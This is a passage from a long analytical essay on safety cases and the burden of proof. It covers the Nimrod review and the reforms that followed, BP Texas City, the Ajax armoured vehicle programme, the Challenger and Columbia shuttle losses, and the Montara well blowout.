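Haddon-Cave blamed Baber and Eagles despite the organisational pressures on them, which he said went some way towards "explaining (whilst not excusing)" what they did. This seems right for the simplest failures, since even a very busy manager can make sure that someone competent reads the contractor's reports. He also criticised people much further up. He thought Cowan should have assessed the effect of the 20% goal before launching it, and that Pledger should have questioned the pace when he found the programme behind schedule and a war approaching. He did not criticise the officers in between, partly because the ministry had designed project teams to run themselves and partly because the good audits gave those officers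 no reason to worry.

The RAF began investigating Baber and Eagles in December 2009. By March 2011, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011), military prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge Baber. Pledger reportedly said that the cuts had nothing to do with the missed design flaw, which was a matter for a different organisation. The source is weak: an anonymous post in the forum thread *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)* relaying a newspaper report. If he did say this, it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Nimrod project team belonged to the organisation he ran.

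### When the decline began

David Hill, a former insider who has written several books about military airworthiness, thinks Haddon-Cave's account of the failures starts too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces them to a supply policy that the RAF developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. Hill argues that the Chief Engineer's organisation continued this policy through the 1990s despite regular warnings from auditors, and that Haddon-Cave had this evidence but left it out. He also argues that Baber should have inherited a continuous safety case task, and did more than his predecessors by commissioning one. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, dates the requirement for safety cases on military aircraft to September 2002.

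Hill's page summarises the 1987 policy without reproducing it, so it can't settle the matter. But some evidence in Chapter 13 supports an earlier date. Haddon-Cave says the 1990s were probably a "golden period" for airworthiness, yet the inspectorate issued its warning in July 1998, under one of the two Chief Engineers he praises most. That warning endorsed findings from the previous two years. He also says that deferred spending built up after the Cold War, and that the RAF lost more than half its flight safety staff, starting with a restructuring in 1996. The 1998 review seems to have accelerated a decline that was already under way.

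An earlier date would take some of the blame off Cowan and Pledger. It would hardly weaken the argument that cuts and reorganisation reduce safety, since Hill also blames savings, though earlier ones.

### BP Texas City

Haddon-Cave compared the Nimrod with BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. During a start-up, workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The refinery operated under a US process safety standard, and investigators did not describe any document called a safety case.

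The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) traced the effects of spending cuts in more detail than Haddon-Cave could. After taking over the Texas City refinery in 1999, BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. Texas City then cut the number of control-board operators in the area from two to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A BP hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery never provided one. A second operator might have been misled too, because a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling as it rose to 158 feet. The vent stack is a stronger example, because cost had discouraged managers from replacing it with a flare system, which would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe.

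BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. Its spokesman pointed out that the company's own accident report did not list them as root causes, EHS Today reported in *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. BP's earlier internal documents make this hard to accept. One from 2002 linked the refinery's equipment problems to a decade of lower maintenance spending. After incidents at a Scottish refinery in 2000, BP officials wrote that "cost pressures inhibited the staff from asking the right questions", which is close to what Haddon-Cave thought had happened to the Nimrod team. Here too the trouble began before the most visible cuts. A required study of the refinery's relief valves was already late when BP took over, and by 2005 it was 13 years overdue.

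In both cases, leaders ordered large savings without assessing the effect on safety. Britain had required nuclear sites to assess organisational changes since April 2000, but the Ministry of Defence adopted a similar rule only in 2006. The Chemical Safety Board asked the US workplace safety regulator to require such assessments for mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. That recommendation was the only one of the board's 26 Texas City recommendations still open in March 2025, according to its *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

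## The Nimrod review's wider critique and the reforms that followed

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod safety case was unusual. His review listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and he repeated the list to nuclear engineers in a 2017 speech. He said the safety case regime had led to "paper safety", meaning documents that satisfy a requirement to show safety without making the system safer. He thought these documents were dangerous in themselves, because they gave people a false sense of security. He gave no figures for how common each shortcoming was, so the list is the judgement of a barrister who had studied one disaster closely. But the regulator that the ministry set up after his review later found some of the same faults for itself.

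### How the documents grow

Haddon-Cave complained, among other things, that safety cases were too long and obscurely written, that they cost too much for the risks they dealt with, and that their authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

Haddon-Cave said that safety cases often included detail for "invoice justification" and to give a report a "thud factor". Customers can judge a report's length more easily than the soundness of its argument. A consultant who spends a month working out that one pipe is dangerous may need only two pages to explain it, but a two-hundred-page report makes a large bill easier to justify.

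Safety cases have also grown for a more innocent reason. Systems have become more complex, and certification standards demand more extensive and detailed analyses, according to Wilson, Kelly and McDermid in *Safety Case Development*. Suppose a standard has 300 clauses and an author answers each on its own page. The report reaches 300 pages before anyone has argued that the system is safe. Each page covers a legitimate question, so nobody has a good reason to delete it, and an author who did would have to explain the gap to the next auditor.

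Giving every hazard equal space makes a long report worse. Suppose a hazard log has 100 two-page entries, one of them about a fire that would kill everyone on board. A reviewer who has three hours and needs three minutes a page will read 60 of the 200 pages. If the entries are in no particular order, the reviewer has a 30% chance of reaching the fatal one. Putting the worst hazards first helps only if the ratings are right. It would not have helped with hazard H73, which the Nimrod project team had rated "Tolerable".

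Obscure language excludes the readers most likely to notice a mistake. A maintainer who knows fuel couplings leak every fortnight can correct a sentence that says they hardly ever leak, but may not recognise the same claim when it appears as a probability in a table.

Some of the bulk is unavoidable because the test results and analyses have to be recorded. The complaint applies more strongly to the safety case report, which people read before deciding whether to accept the risk.

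### Writing to comply

Haddon-Cave found that people often wrote safety cases only because a rule required them. They followed the same mechanical format each time and usually gave the answer the customer wanted. He called this a "secretarial exercise" and said that secretaries had prepared the documents in some consultancies.

An author who works this way fills in the heading for each system and stops, so they can easily miss a hazard like the Nimrod's, which came from two systems in combination.

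These problems were worst for old aircraft, whose safety cases were often "archaeological exercises" in digging out design and compliance documents from decades earlier. Those documents described the aircraft as designed, so the safety cases missed the effects of age. On the Nimrod, some of the insulation around the hot ducting had worn away or was missing, which nobody could have learned from the original drawings.

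John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, told Haddon-Cave that it was counterproductive to try to reconstruct the safety case an old system should have had. They wanted authors to start from how people operate the system now, identify the hazards and check whether the controls are good enough. The case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should name the areas that still need work. This makes it much easier for an author to report an open hazard, because it helps show where money should go next instead of undermining a claim that the aircraft is safe.

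### Outsourcing and the missing operators

Project teams routinely hired consultants who had little practical knowledge of the equipment and might never have seen it in person. A consultant in a distant office works mostly from documents the customer sends, and has no way of knowing if one of them wrongly describes how crews use a duct.

Haddon-Cave also criticised the lack of input from operators and maintainers, and the habit of leaving finished safety cases on a shelf. These faults are connected, because people who had no part in writing a safety case may not know that it exists. If so, they won't consult it when they change how they use the aircraft, or tell the people who wrote it when an assumption is no longer true. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about consultants and audits in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999.

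The Nimrod case fits this description only partly, because BAE Systems knew the design far better than an ordinary consultancy would have. However, the company lacked knowledge of how the aircraft was flown and maintained from day to day.

### Audits that stop at the process

Another of the twelve shortcomings is that auditors checked the process for producing a safety case rather than whether the safety case was correct. An auditor can find out from an office whether a team keeps a hazard log, holds its meetings and collects the right signatures. To test whether the safety case is correct, the auditor has to pick a claim, such as "this bay has a fire suppression system", and inspect the aircraft. That takes longer and requires someone who understands the aircraft. This focus on process explains how auditors could praise the Nimrod team's hazard log six months after the team had put a fatal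 error in it.

Haddon-Cave recommended an article by Kelly, *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), which describes seven "traps". Several repeat points from the twelve shortcomings. Kelly warns against treating the document as the goal, piling up routine detail that never becomes an argument, and producing "shelf-ware". He also says that developers write "apologetic" safety cases, which defend systems that don't quite work as intended, to avoid an expensive redesign.

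Kelly's "approximation to the truth" is more subtle. An author claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, which contains exceptions. The claim is worded as a finding but leaves out the exceptions, so a senior person who reads only the summary won't learn about them.

Another trap he describes is an imbalance of skills. A safety case needs someone who can build the argument and someone who can attack it, and the second is often missing. Haddon-Cave does not say this as directly in any of his twelve points, but the imbalance probably explains the failure of the Nimrod's independent adviser as well as any of them.

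Kelly also warns that a large, colourful Goal Structuring Notation chart can give the people who write and read it too much confidence in the argument. The number of boxes does not show how good the argument is. Haddon-Cave had seen charts that were yards long.

### Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if people used them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise Risk Case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The regulator would own the Risk Case, and the regulator or the armed services would write it instead of industry. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major part in the work.

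He summed up the style he wanted in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Most of these principles address the length of the documents or the difficulty of using them, while "home-grown" addresses outsourcing.

The weakness of SHAPED is that none of its six principles requires the argument to be true or anyone to challenge it. Engineers at RAF Kinloss could have followed all six in a two-page Risk Case written in plain English and still wrongly stated that the dry bay had a fire suppression system. They would have been much less likely to make that mistake than someone in an office at Chadderton, which is the best argument for the home-grown principle.

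But in-house work did not protect the Nimrod, since the ministry's own project team rated H73. A ministry also needs people able to do the work. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), argues that a government that runs down its own expertise has to rely on companies' claims about what they can deliver, by when and at what price. Such a government probably has to rely on their claims about safety too.

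Giving the Risk Case to the regulator is harder to defend. A regulator that owned the argument would be judging its own work, and the operator would have less reason to feel responsible for it. The new name might have helped a little, but it could not have done much alone. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, quotes a definition of a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are ALARP, and people asked to confirm something tend to conclude that they can.

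### What the ministry adopted

On 17 December 2009, seven weeks after the review came out, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth announced the government's response in the House of Commons. It included a military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management and the ministry's relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). In a statement published by The Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave praised the ministry's "speed and thoroughness" and looked forward to full implementation.

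The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010 and regulates every aircraft on the UK's military register. Its Regulatory Article 1205 requires duty holders, the people accountable for the risk to life, to show in a safety case how they manage that risk. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains how to follow the rule. Each duty holder is a named person who has to answer for the risk, and so has a strong reason to read the safety case. On the Nimrod, responsibility had passed down to a civilian safety manager who lacked the experience for it.

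| What Haddon-Cave recommended | What the ministry did |
|---|---|
| Keep the safety case, but slim it down | Kept it, though the regulator later found that many were still stores of evidence |
| Rename it the "Risk Case" | Kept the name "Safety Case" |
| Have one case for each type of aircraft, owned by the regulator | Adopted a single case for each aircraft system, owned by the operator |
| Write it in-house and not in industry | Still lets contractors write much of it |
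| Give operators and maintainers a major role | Made the operator responsible, but equipment teams often continued to lead the work |

The Ministry of Defence still uses the old name, "safety case". In 2024 it called the relevant part of its safety policy "Risk Assessments and Safety Cases", and its procedures for buying equipment describe the safety case as best practice. It also kept the definition in which the author argues that a system "is safe", despite the advice from York. The ministry was probably right to depart from the review on ownership, because the authority can challenge an argument more freely if an operator has made it.

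By the middle of the 2010s the authority was unhappy with the results. People used the term "safety case" loosely and with many different prefixes, and the authority's auditors found that the people buying new aircraft often did not understand what a good one was for. The authority admitted that "all too often" an air safety case was just a repository of evidence, with no coherent thread connecting it to the claim. It compared such safety cases to Haddon-Cave's "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper".

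The authority hired Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities, to find out why. In its October 2016 report, Niteworks said the rules should define a safety case built on an argument, set in a stated context and maintained for the life of the aircraft. It also said the case should cover all eight of the areas the ministry uses to plan a military capability, including equipment, training, personnel, logistics and organisation. This would have mattered on the Nimrod, because a case about equipment alone can easily leave out how crews use that equipment.

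Niteworks also addressed the problem of safety cases being started too late. If work on a safety case begins after the design is finished, the operator can usually deal with a hazard only by restricting how crews fly the aircraft. Niteworks therefore recommended that safety requirements influence what the ministry buys, and that the authority be able to endorse a project's safety case at major milestones and before it registers the aircraft. The authority accepted the recommendations and put them into Article 1205 and the manual where it thought appropriate.

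The admission covers about the first six years of the new system, before these changes, so it can't show whether the later rules worked. It does show that a new regulator and named duty holders were not enough to end paper safety. Duty holders can insist on seeing a safety argument, but they also need people who know how to write one.

The critique has also spread beyond defence. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps that the Nimrod review identified.

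### The death of Sean Cunningham

On 8 November 2011, Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham, a pilot in the RAF's Red Arrows display team, was in a Hawk jet on the ground at RAF Scampton when his ejection seat fired. The main parachute did not open, and he died. In 2018 the seat's manufacturer, Martin-Baker, pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and a judge fined it £1.1 million.

A lecture published by the German university HAW Hamburg (2025) gives the technical cause as the failure of a seat component. It lists communication, culture, procedure, component design and risk assessment as major contributing factors, most of which could also apply to the Nimrod.

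However, the case is weak evidence against the reforms. The Military Aviation Authority was only about a year and a half old, and the RAF had used the Hawk for decades. Nobody could have re-examined every component of every aircraft in that time. The case is better evidence that old hazards can outlast a change in the rules, because a new regulator inherits the existing aircraft, manuals and suppliers. The authority can tell a duty holder to account for the risk of an ejection seat, but the duty holder still depends on the manufacturer to explain how the seat can fail.

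### Ajax

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army in south Wales. The Army had planned to deploy a brigade with them by 2020. During trials, soldiers reported that noise and vibration were harming them. In December 2021, a Ministry of Defence review found failings in how officials had handled these concerns and in how the ministry buys equipment generally (Ministry of Defence, 2022). That prompted an inquiry by a barrister, whose *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) made 24 recommendations.

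In early November 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard declared that Ajax had reached "initial operating capability", which the Army needs before it can send a squadron on operations. The day before, he had taken the unusual step of asking five senior people, including the heads of the Army and the programme, for reassurance about safety. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that they gave it. Later that month the Army halted Titan Storm, an exercise on Salisbury Plain, after eight days because soldiers had fallen ill.

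At first 35 people reported symptoms. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reported in January that doctors had found two of them had conditions unrelated to Ajax, which is probably why later accounts give the number as 33. By January 25 had returned to duty, and by April all of them had.

Army investigators found no single cause. Pollard (2026) told Parliament that noise and vibration during the exercise had been below the legal exposure limits. The illness probably came from a combination of wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, cold, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in training and experience. If so, Ajax shows that a vehicle can comply with the limit for each hazard and still make its crew ill when several hazards act together, much as the Nimrod's duct and refuelling valve were dangerous only in combination.

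The advice to ministers had a different fault. Pollard relied on these submissions to decide whether the Army could use the vehicle, so they did a similar job to a safety case report, although they were not safety cases. A review of the advice, published in January 2026, found that officials had accurately called Ajax safe to operate but had not told ministers the full extent of the known risks taken together, particularly the risk of vibration injuries. This is very close to what Kelly calls the "approximation to the truth". Pollard said people had raised problems which never reached the right level. He withdrew the declaration, and the head of the programme left the role.

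A further review, by the engineering and project specialist Jonathan Simcock, was published on 30 November 2026. It found that when Pollard made the declaration, the vehicles were "well short" of the quality needed for real operations. They were unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns, and pointed to optimism bias, poor communication and failures in listening and assurance. So the people who reassured Pollard were wrong but apparently believed what they said. *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026) also reports that the Army had not listened to its soldiers. The commander of its land forces, Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, accepted this.

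Sheldon had already found many of the shortcomings. All the programme's leaders had changed in between, and Simcock took this as a clear sign that the causes were cultural and systemic. This is a stronger test of that explanation than the Nimrod case, where the same few people were in charge of the safety case work throughout and nobody can say whether others would have done better. It isn't conclusive, because the new leaders inherited the vehicles and the contract as well as the culture.

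### Why the air reforms did not reach the Army's vehicles

The Military Aviation Authority regulates aircraft, so its rules never applied to Ajax. The Army did have general duties. The September 2026 version of the Ministry of Defence's safety policy requires "commanders, managers and accountable persons" to make sure that someone has properly assessed the risks of their work. But when a rule covers so many people, each can more easily assume that someone else has acted.

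In April 2026, more than sixteen years after the Nimrod review, Pollard said the Army would take lessons from aviation and connect Ajax's design, maintenance and operation with a "common thread". Named people in the chain of command would hold separate responsibilities for operating the vehicle and for maintaining it, so that a wish to use it could not override safety. The leader of the Nimrod project team had faced the same conflict because he was also its project engineer.

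Pollard presented this as new, which is good evidence that the Army had not been working that way with Ajax. But aviation's rules might not have prevented the injuries. The authority's own audits show that air safety cases had serious weaknesses under those rules, and the failure to pass on soldiers' complaints had at least as much to do with who listened as with who held which post.

At the end of 2026 the Army had resumed limited training with Ajax. The ministry had approved another £2.2 billion, which took the programme's cost above £8 billion, but most of the new money is for support it had always planned to buy. Some will pay for changes soldiers asked for and, if trials succeed, an automatic track tensioner. The tensioner would address one of the suspected causes of the illness without relying on crews to set the track correctly. General Dynamics has to report to Pollard's office on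 quality every 30 days, and Pollard says that when the Army does more will depend on evidence, not an artificial timetable.

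## Challenger, Columbia and the reversed burden of proof

NASA used hazard reports, a list of critical items and waivers to do the job of a safety case for the Space Shuttle, though it had no document by that name. Critical items were parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. When one broke a design rule, managers could sign a waiver that gave reasons for flying anyway. NASA relied on these documents when it launched Challenger on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 16 January 2003. Each flight ended in an accident that killed seven people. Both times, engineers had been worried beforehand but could not prove that the danger was real.

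### The seal in Challenger's booster

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was made of steel cases stacked end to end. At each "field joint" between cases, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the trouble with the booster joint to a 1977 pressure test. Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, expected the joint to close under pressure, but it opened slightly, so the backup ring could lose contact. In a 1979 memo, engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable", and the Commission found no reply to the memo.

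Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the joint had no dependable backup. NASA's rules required one, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers thought the second ring would still work in all but the worst cases, and some tracking documents still listed it as a backup. People who relied on the waiver to justify flying with one working seal believed the joint had two.

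Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches, but nobody raised this at the readiness review for the next flight. After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and showed in a laboratory that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers accepted that margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying.

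In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, though it eroded too. Thiokol's maximum for erosion applied only if the first ring sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which was meant to stay in force until someone solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

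Mulloy's explanation was that the pre-launch leak test had used too little pressure to reveal a bad ring, so Marshall raised the pressure. This was plausible, but the test also made the rings more likely to burn, because it blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach them. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% at the next and 88% at the highest.

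### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the low 20s Fahrenheit (about −5°C) overnight. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. When asked to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't.

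George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was in effect inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later the company rejoined the call, said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. The top officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument.

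Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He had an interest in explaining why he had changed his mind, but Boisjoly, who never changed his, described the meeting in the same way. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, but the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

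The Commission's own finding about a reversed burden of proof concerned a different hazard, the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part that carried the crew), told NASA that it could not assure them that flying was safe. The Commission thought NASA had seemed to demand proof that flying was unsafe, but the Commission also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and ruled out ice as a cause of the accident.

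### What the temperature record showed

During the call, someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Field joints had been damaged on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures cover most of the range in which the Shuttle had flown, so anyone who looked only at the flights with damage, as the managers did, would see no clear pattern.

The Commission added the flights without damage:

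| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The Commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one of them sank before anyone could inspect them, so the table omits that flight. The 16 undamaged flights matter because they show that damage was uncommon in warm weather. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest.

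The higher leak-test pressure is unlikely to explain the link between cold and damage, although all four cold flights came after Marshall had raised the pressure for field joints. Of the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, but only two of the 11 warm ones did. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six damaged ones would be about 1 in 90.

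This record did not prove that the joint would fail at 31°F (−1°C), the Commission's figure for Challenger's launch, because that was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight and all the damaged flights had come home safely. But it gave no support for launching at that temperature, and Thiokol also had direct evidence of the effect of cold. In a bench test, its engineers squeezed an O-ring and then moved the metal away, as would happen in the joint. In a real booster, the ring would have a fraction of a second to recover. In the test, it stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not recovered after ten minutes.

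### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the whole vehicle was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

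The engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and those at Marshall 1 in 300, while NASA's managers again claimed 1 in 100,000. The shuttle's later record fits the higher estimates of risk better. Columbia was the second loss in 113 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses by then would have been less than one in a million, compared with about 31% if it had been 1 in 100.

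Feynman also objected to the claim that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. He argued that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under normal load, because its designers did not intend it to crack. He found similar reasoning about cracked turbine blades in the main engines, where people could treat the cracks as a maintenance problem as long as no blade had broken off.

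### Foam becomes a maintenance problem

NASA came to treat foam in the same way. The Shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and the original requirements allowed the tank to shed almost no debris, because even a thumbnail could mark some of the orbiter's heat-resistant surfaces. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the orbiter so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographs of foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with imagery.

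Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge where the orbiter was attached to the tank. NASA recorded the first known loss there, in 1983, as an anomaly that it had to resolve before the next flight. It closed the entry because workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause of the foam loss. Over the years, staff came to call foam strikes a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repair work between flights.

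In October 2002, foam from the same ramp hit a booster. This time managers declined to record an anomaly and instead asked for a study, whose deadline slipped until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's. The managers were also trying to meet a launch date of 19 February 2004 for a section of the International Space Station, and NASA headquarters had sent them a screensaver that counted down to it.

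The managers justified flying partly by claiming in writing that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of them with known losses from the ramp. Only those three flights provided much evidence of what a large piece could do, and three harmless results are weak evidence. The managers also wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no foam coming off the ramp at 99%, but the Board later found that it had come off on about 10% of flights. Linda Ham accepted these reasons at the review. She later chaired the team managing Columbia's mission and called the reasons "lousy" while Columbia was in orbit.

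### Columbia in orbit

Foam from the ramp struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a model that predicted how deeply debris would dig into tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the piece was about 400 times larger than those used to calibrate the model. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, but the engineers discounted this because they knew the model tended to overestimate damage. They had learned that from small debris, so it was a poor reason to dismiss the result for a large piece. The foam had in fact hit a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge rather than tile.

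Managers turned down the engineers' requests for pictures of the wing from military cameras. They asked the engineers to show that the images were necessary, which was hard without the images. After a debris strike in 1988, Mission Control had told the Atlantis crew to inspect their orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm on this flight, so outside pictures mattered more. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February. The Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making its engineers show that the orbiter was unsafe.

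### Normalization of deviance

The Board borrowed the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the Challenger launch decision in a 1996 book. It means gradually accepting a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed from it yet. Engineers see something the design does not allow, analyse it and decide that it is tolerable. The next time it happens, they compare it with the last time instead of with the design. The fuel leaks on the Nimrod had become familiar in much the same way.

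This is different from rule-breaking. Vaughan argued that the people who launched Challenger had mostly followed NASA's rules. Mulloy had the authority to waive his own launch constraint, and headquarters had approved the waiver for the joint. Marshall did break NASA's rules by failing to report launch constraints to a higher level of management. But an auditor checking the joint's waiver for missing signatures would have found little wrong.

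Normalization can be hard to distinguish from reasonable learning, because engineers should relax a requirement if experience shows that it was too strict. NASA's definition of an "in-family" problem helps to separate the two, because it required staff to have experienced the problem before, analysed it and understood it. Staff had seen foam loss and O-ring erosion before, but they did not understand either well enough to predict how bad the next case could be. When erosion passed Thiokol's calculated maximum in 1985, an engineer who was learning from experience would have stopped trusting the calculation, but NASA attributed the result to the leak test and kept flying.

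### What changes with the default

The rules "do not fly unless shown safe" and "fly unless shown unsafe" lead to different decisions only when the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Thiokol's managers called their data inconclusive, so the choice of rule decided whether Challenger flew.

Suppose NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the vehicle, and the evidence shows only that the risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. NASA would ground the Shuttle under the strict default, because the risk might be 1 in 10, but launch it under the lax one, because the risk might be 1 in 1,000. Twenty-four successful flights, like the patrol boats' clean record, do not narrow the range much.

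The default also determines who has to find the missing evidence. A manager who wants to launch has to pay for the tests under the strict default, but under the lax one a worried engineer has to obtain them, often from that same manager. Since October 1985, Boisjoly had been trying to get more data on how O-rings recovered their shape, and Columbia's engineers needed pictures that only their managers could request. Refusing a test under the lax default therefore makes a launch easier to justify.

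### Whether any launch could meet the strict default

One objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody could ever prove a launch safe. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, rockets of every type still failed 2–5% of the time in 2003. The Board accepted that anyone who wants to go to space must take risks. If "safe" means certain to succeed, that requirement would have kept every Shuttle on the ground.

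But the strict default can require something less than certainty, such as staying within tested conditions, or stating the remaining risk and having someone accept it openly. Thiokol's temperature limit was easy to meet, because all 24 earlier flights had met it, and early that evening the company had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Erosion was a harder problem, since it also happened in warm weather. A strict manager would have grounded the fleet until engineers had redesigned the joint. NASA did this after the accident, and no shuttle flew for more than two and a half years.

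The objection is strongest for foam. Debris hit the orbiter on every flight, so a manager who enforced the original requirement literally would have ended the programme in 1981. NASA had to relax the requirement, but it could first have tested how large a piece of foam the wing could withstand. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and broke a large hole in it.

The objection does not excuse refusing images. Once Columbia was in orbit, being strict meant only assuming the wing was damaged until pictures showed otherwise. That would have taken some camera time and perhaps caused some disruption to the mission.

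## Offshore drilling at Montara and on the Deepwater Horizon

Under a safety case regime, an operator cannot legally start work until a regulator accepts its safety case. Australia copied this system from Britain, which had adopted it after Piper Alpha. The Australian regime was in force on 21 August 2009, when a well in the Montara oilfield in the Timor Sea had a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas. On 20 April 2010 a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. The US rules there did not require a safety case.

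### The barriers in the Montara well

An oil well is a hole lined with steel pipe, called casing. Crews pump cement down the casing to seal its lower end and add other barriers above in case the cement fails. In March 2009 PTTEP Australasia, the local arm of a Thai oil company, suspended a Montara well called H1, sealing it so that a rig could return to finish it. The *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) found that none of the barriers met the company's own standards.

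| What the company relied on | What was true of the well |
|---|---|
| Cement sealed the bottom of the casing | Fluid had probably displaced much of the cement, and nobody had pressure-tested it |
| A metal cap on the 9⅝-inch casing would hold back oil and gas | The manufacturer had not intended the cap as a barrier against a blowout, and nobody had tested it in place |
| A second cap covered the 13⅜-inch casing | Nobody had installed it |
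| The fluid left in the well was heavy enough to hold the oil down | It was not, and nobody was monitoring it |

The cement job had visibly gone wrong. Valves failed, plugs did not seal and fluid rushed back unexpectedly. The company's daily drilling report included enough of this to show that the seal was suspect, but its senior staff did not understand what they read. They had also chosen the 9⅝-inch cap instead of a cement plug, which according to an internal form would save US$50,000 in rig time, the cost of an hour or two of drilling at the daily rates Borthwick heard in evidence.

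The rig, the West Atlas, came back in August. Its crew found the second cap missing and the exposed threads corroded, so they removed the remaining cap to clean the threads. The company's well construction manager decided not to put it back. The rig then moved to another of the platform's five wells, leaving H1 open to the air above an untested cement seal. H1 blew out 15 hours later.

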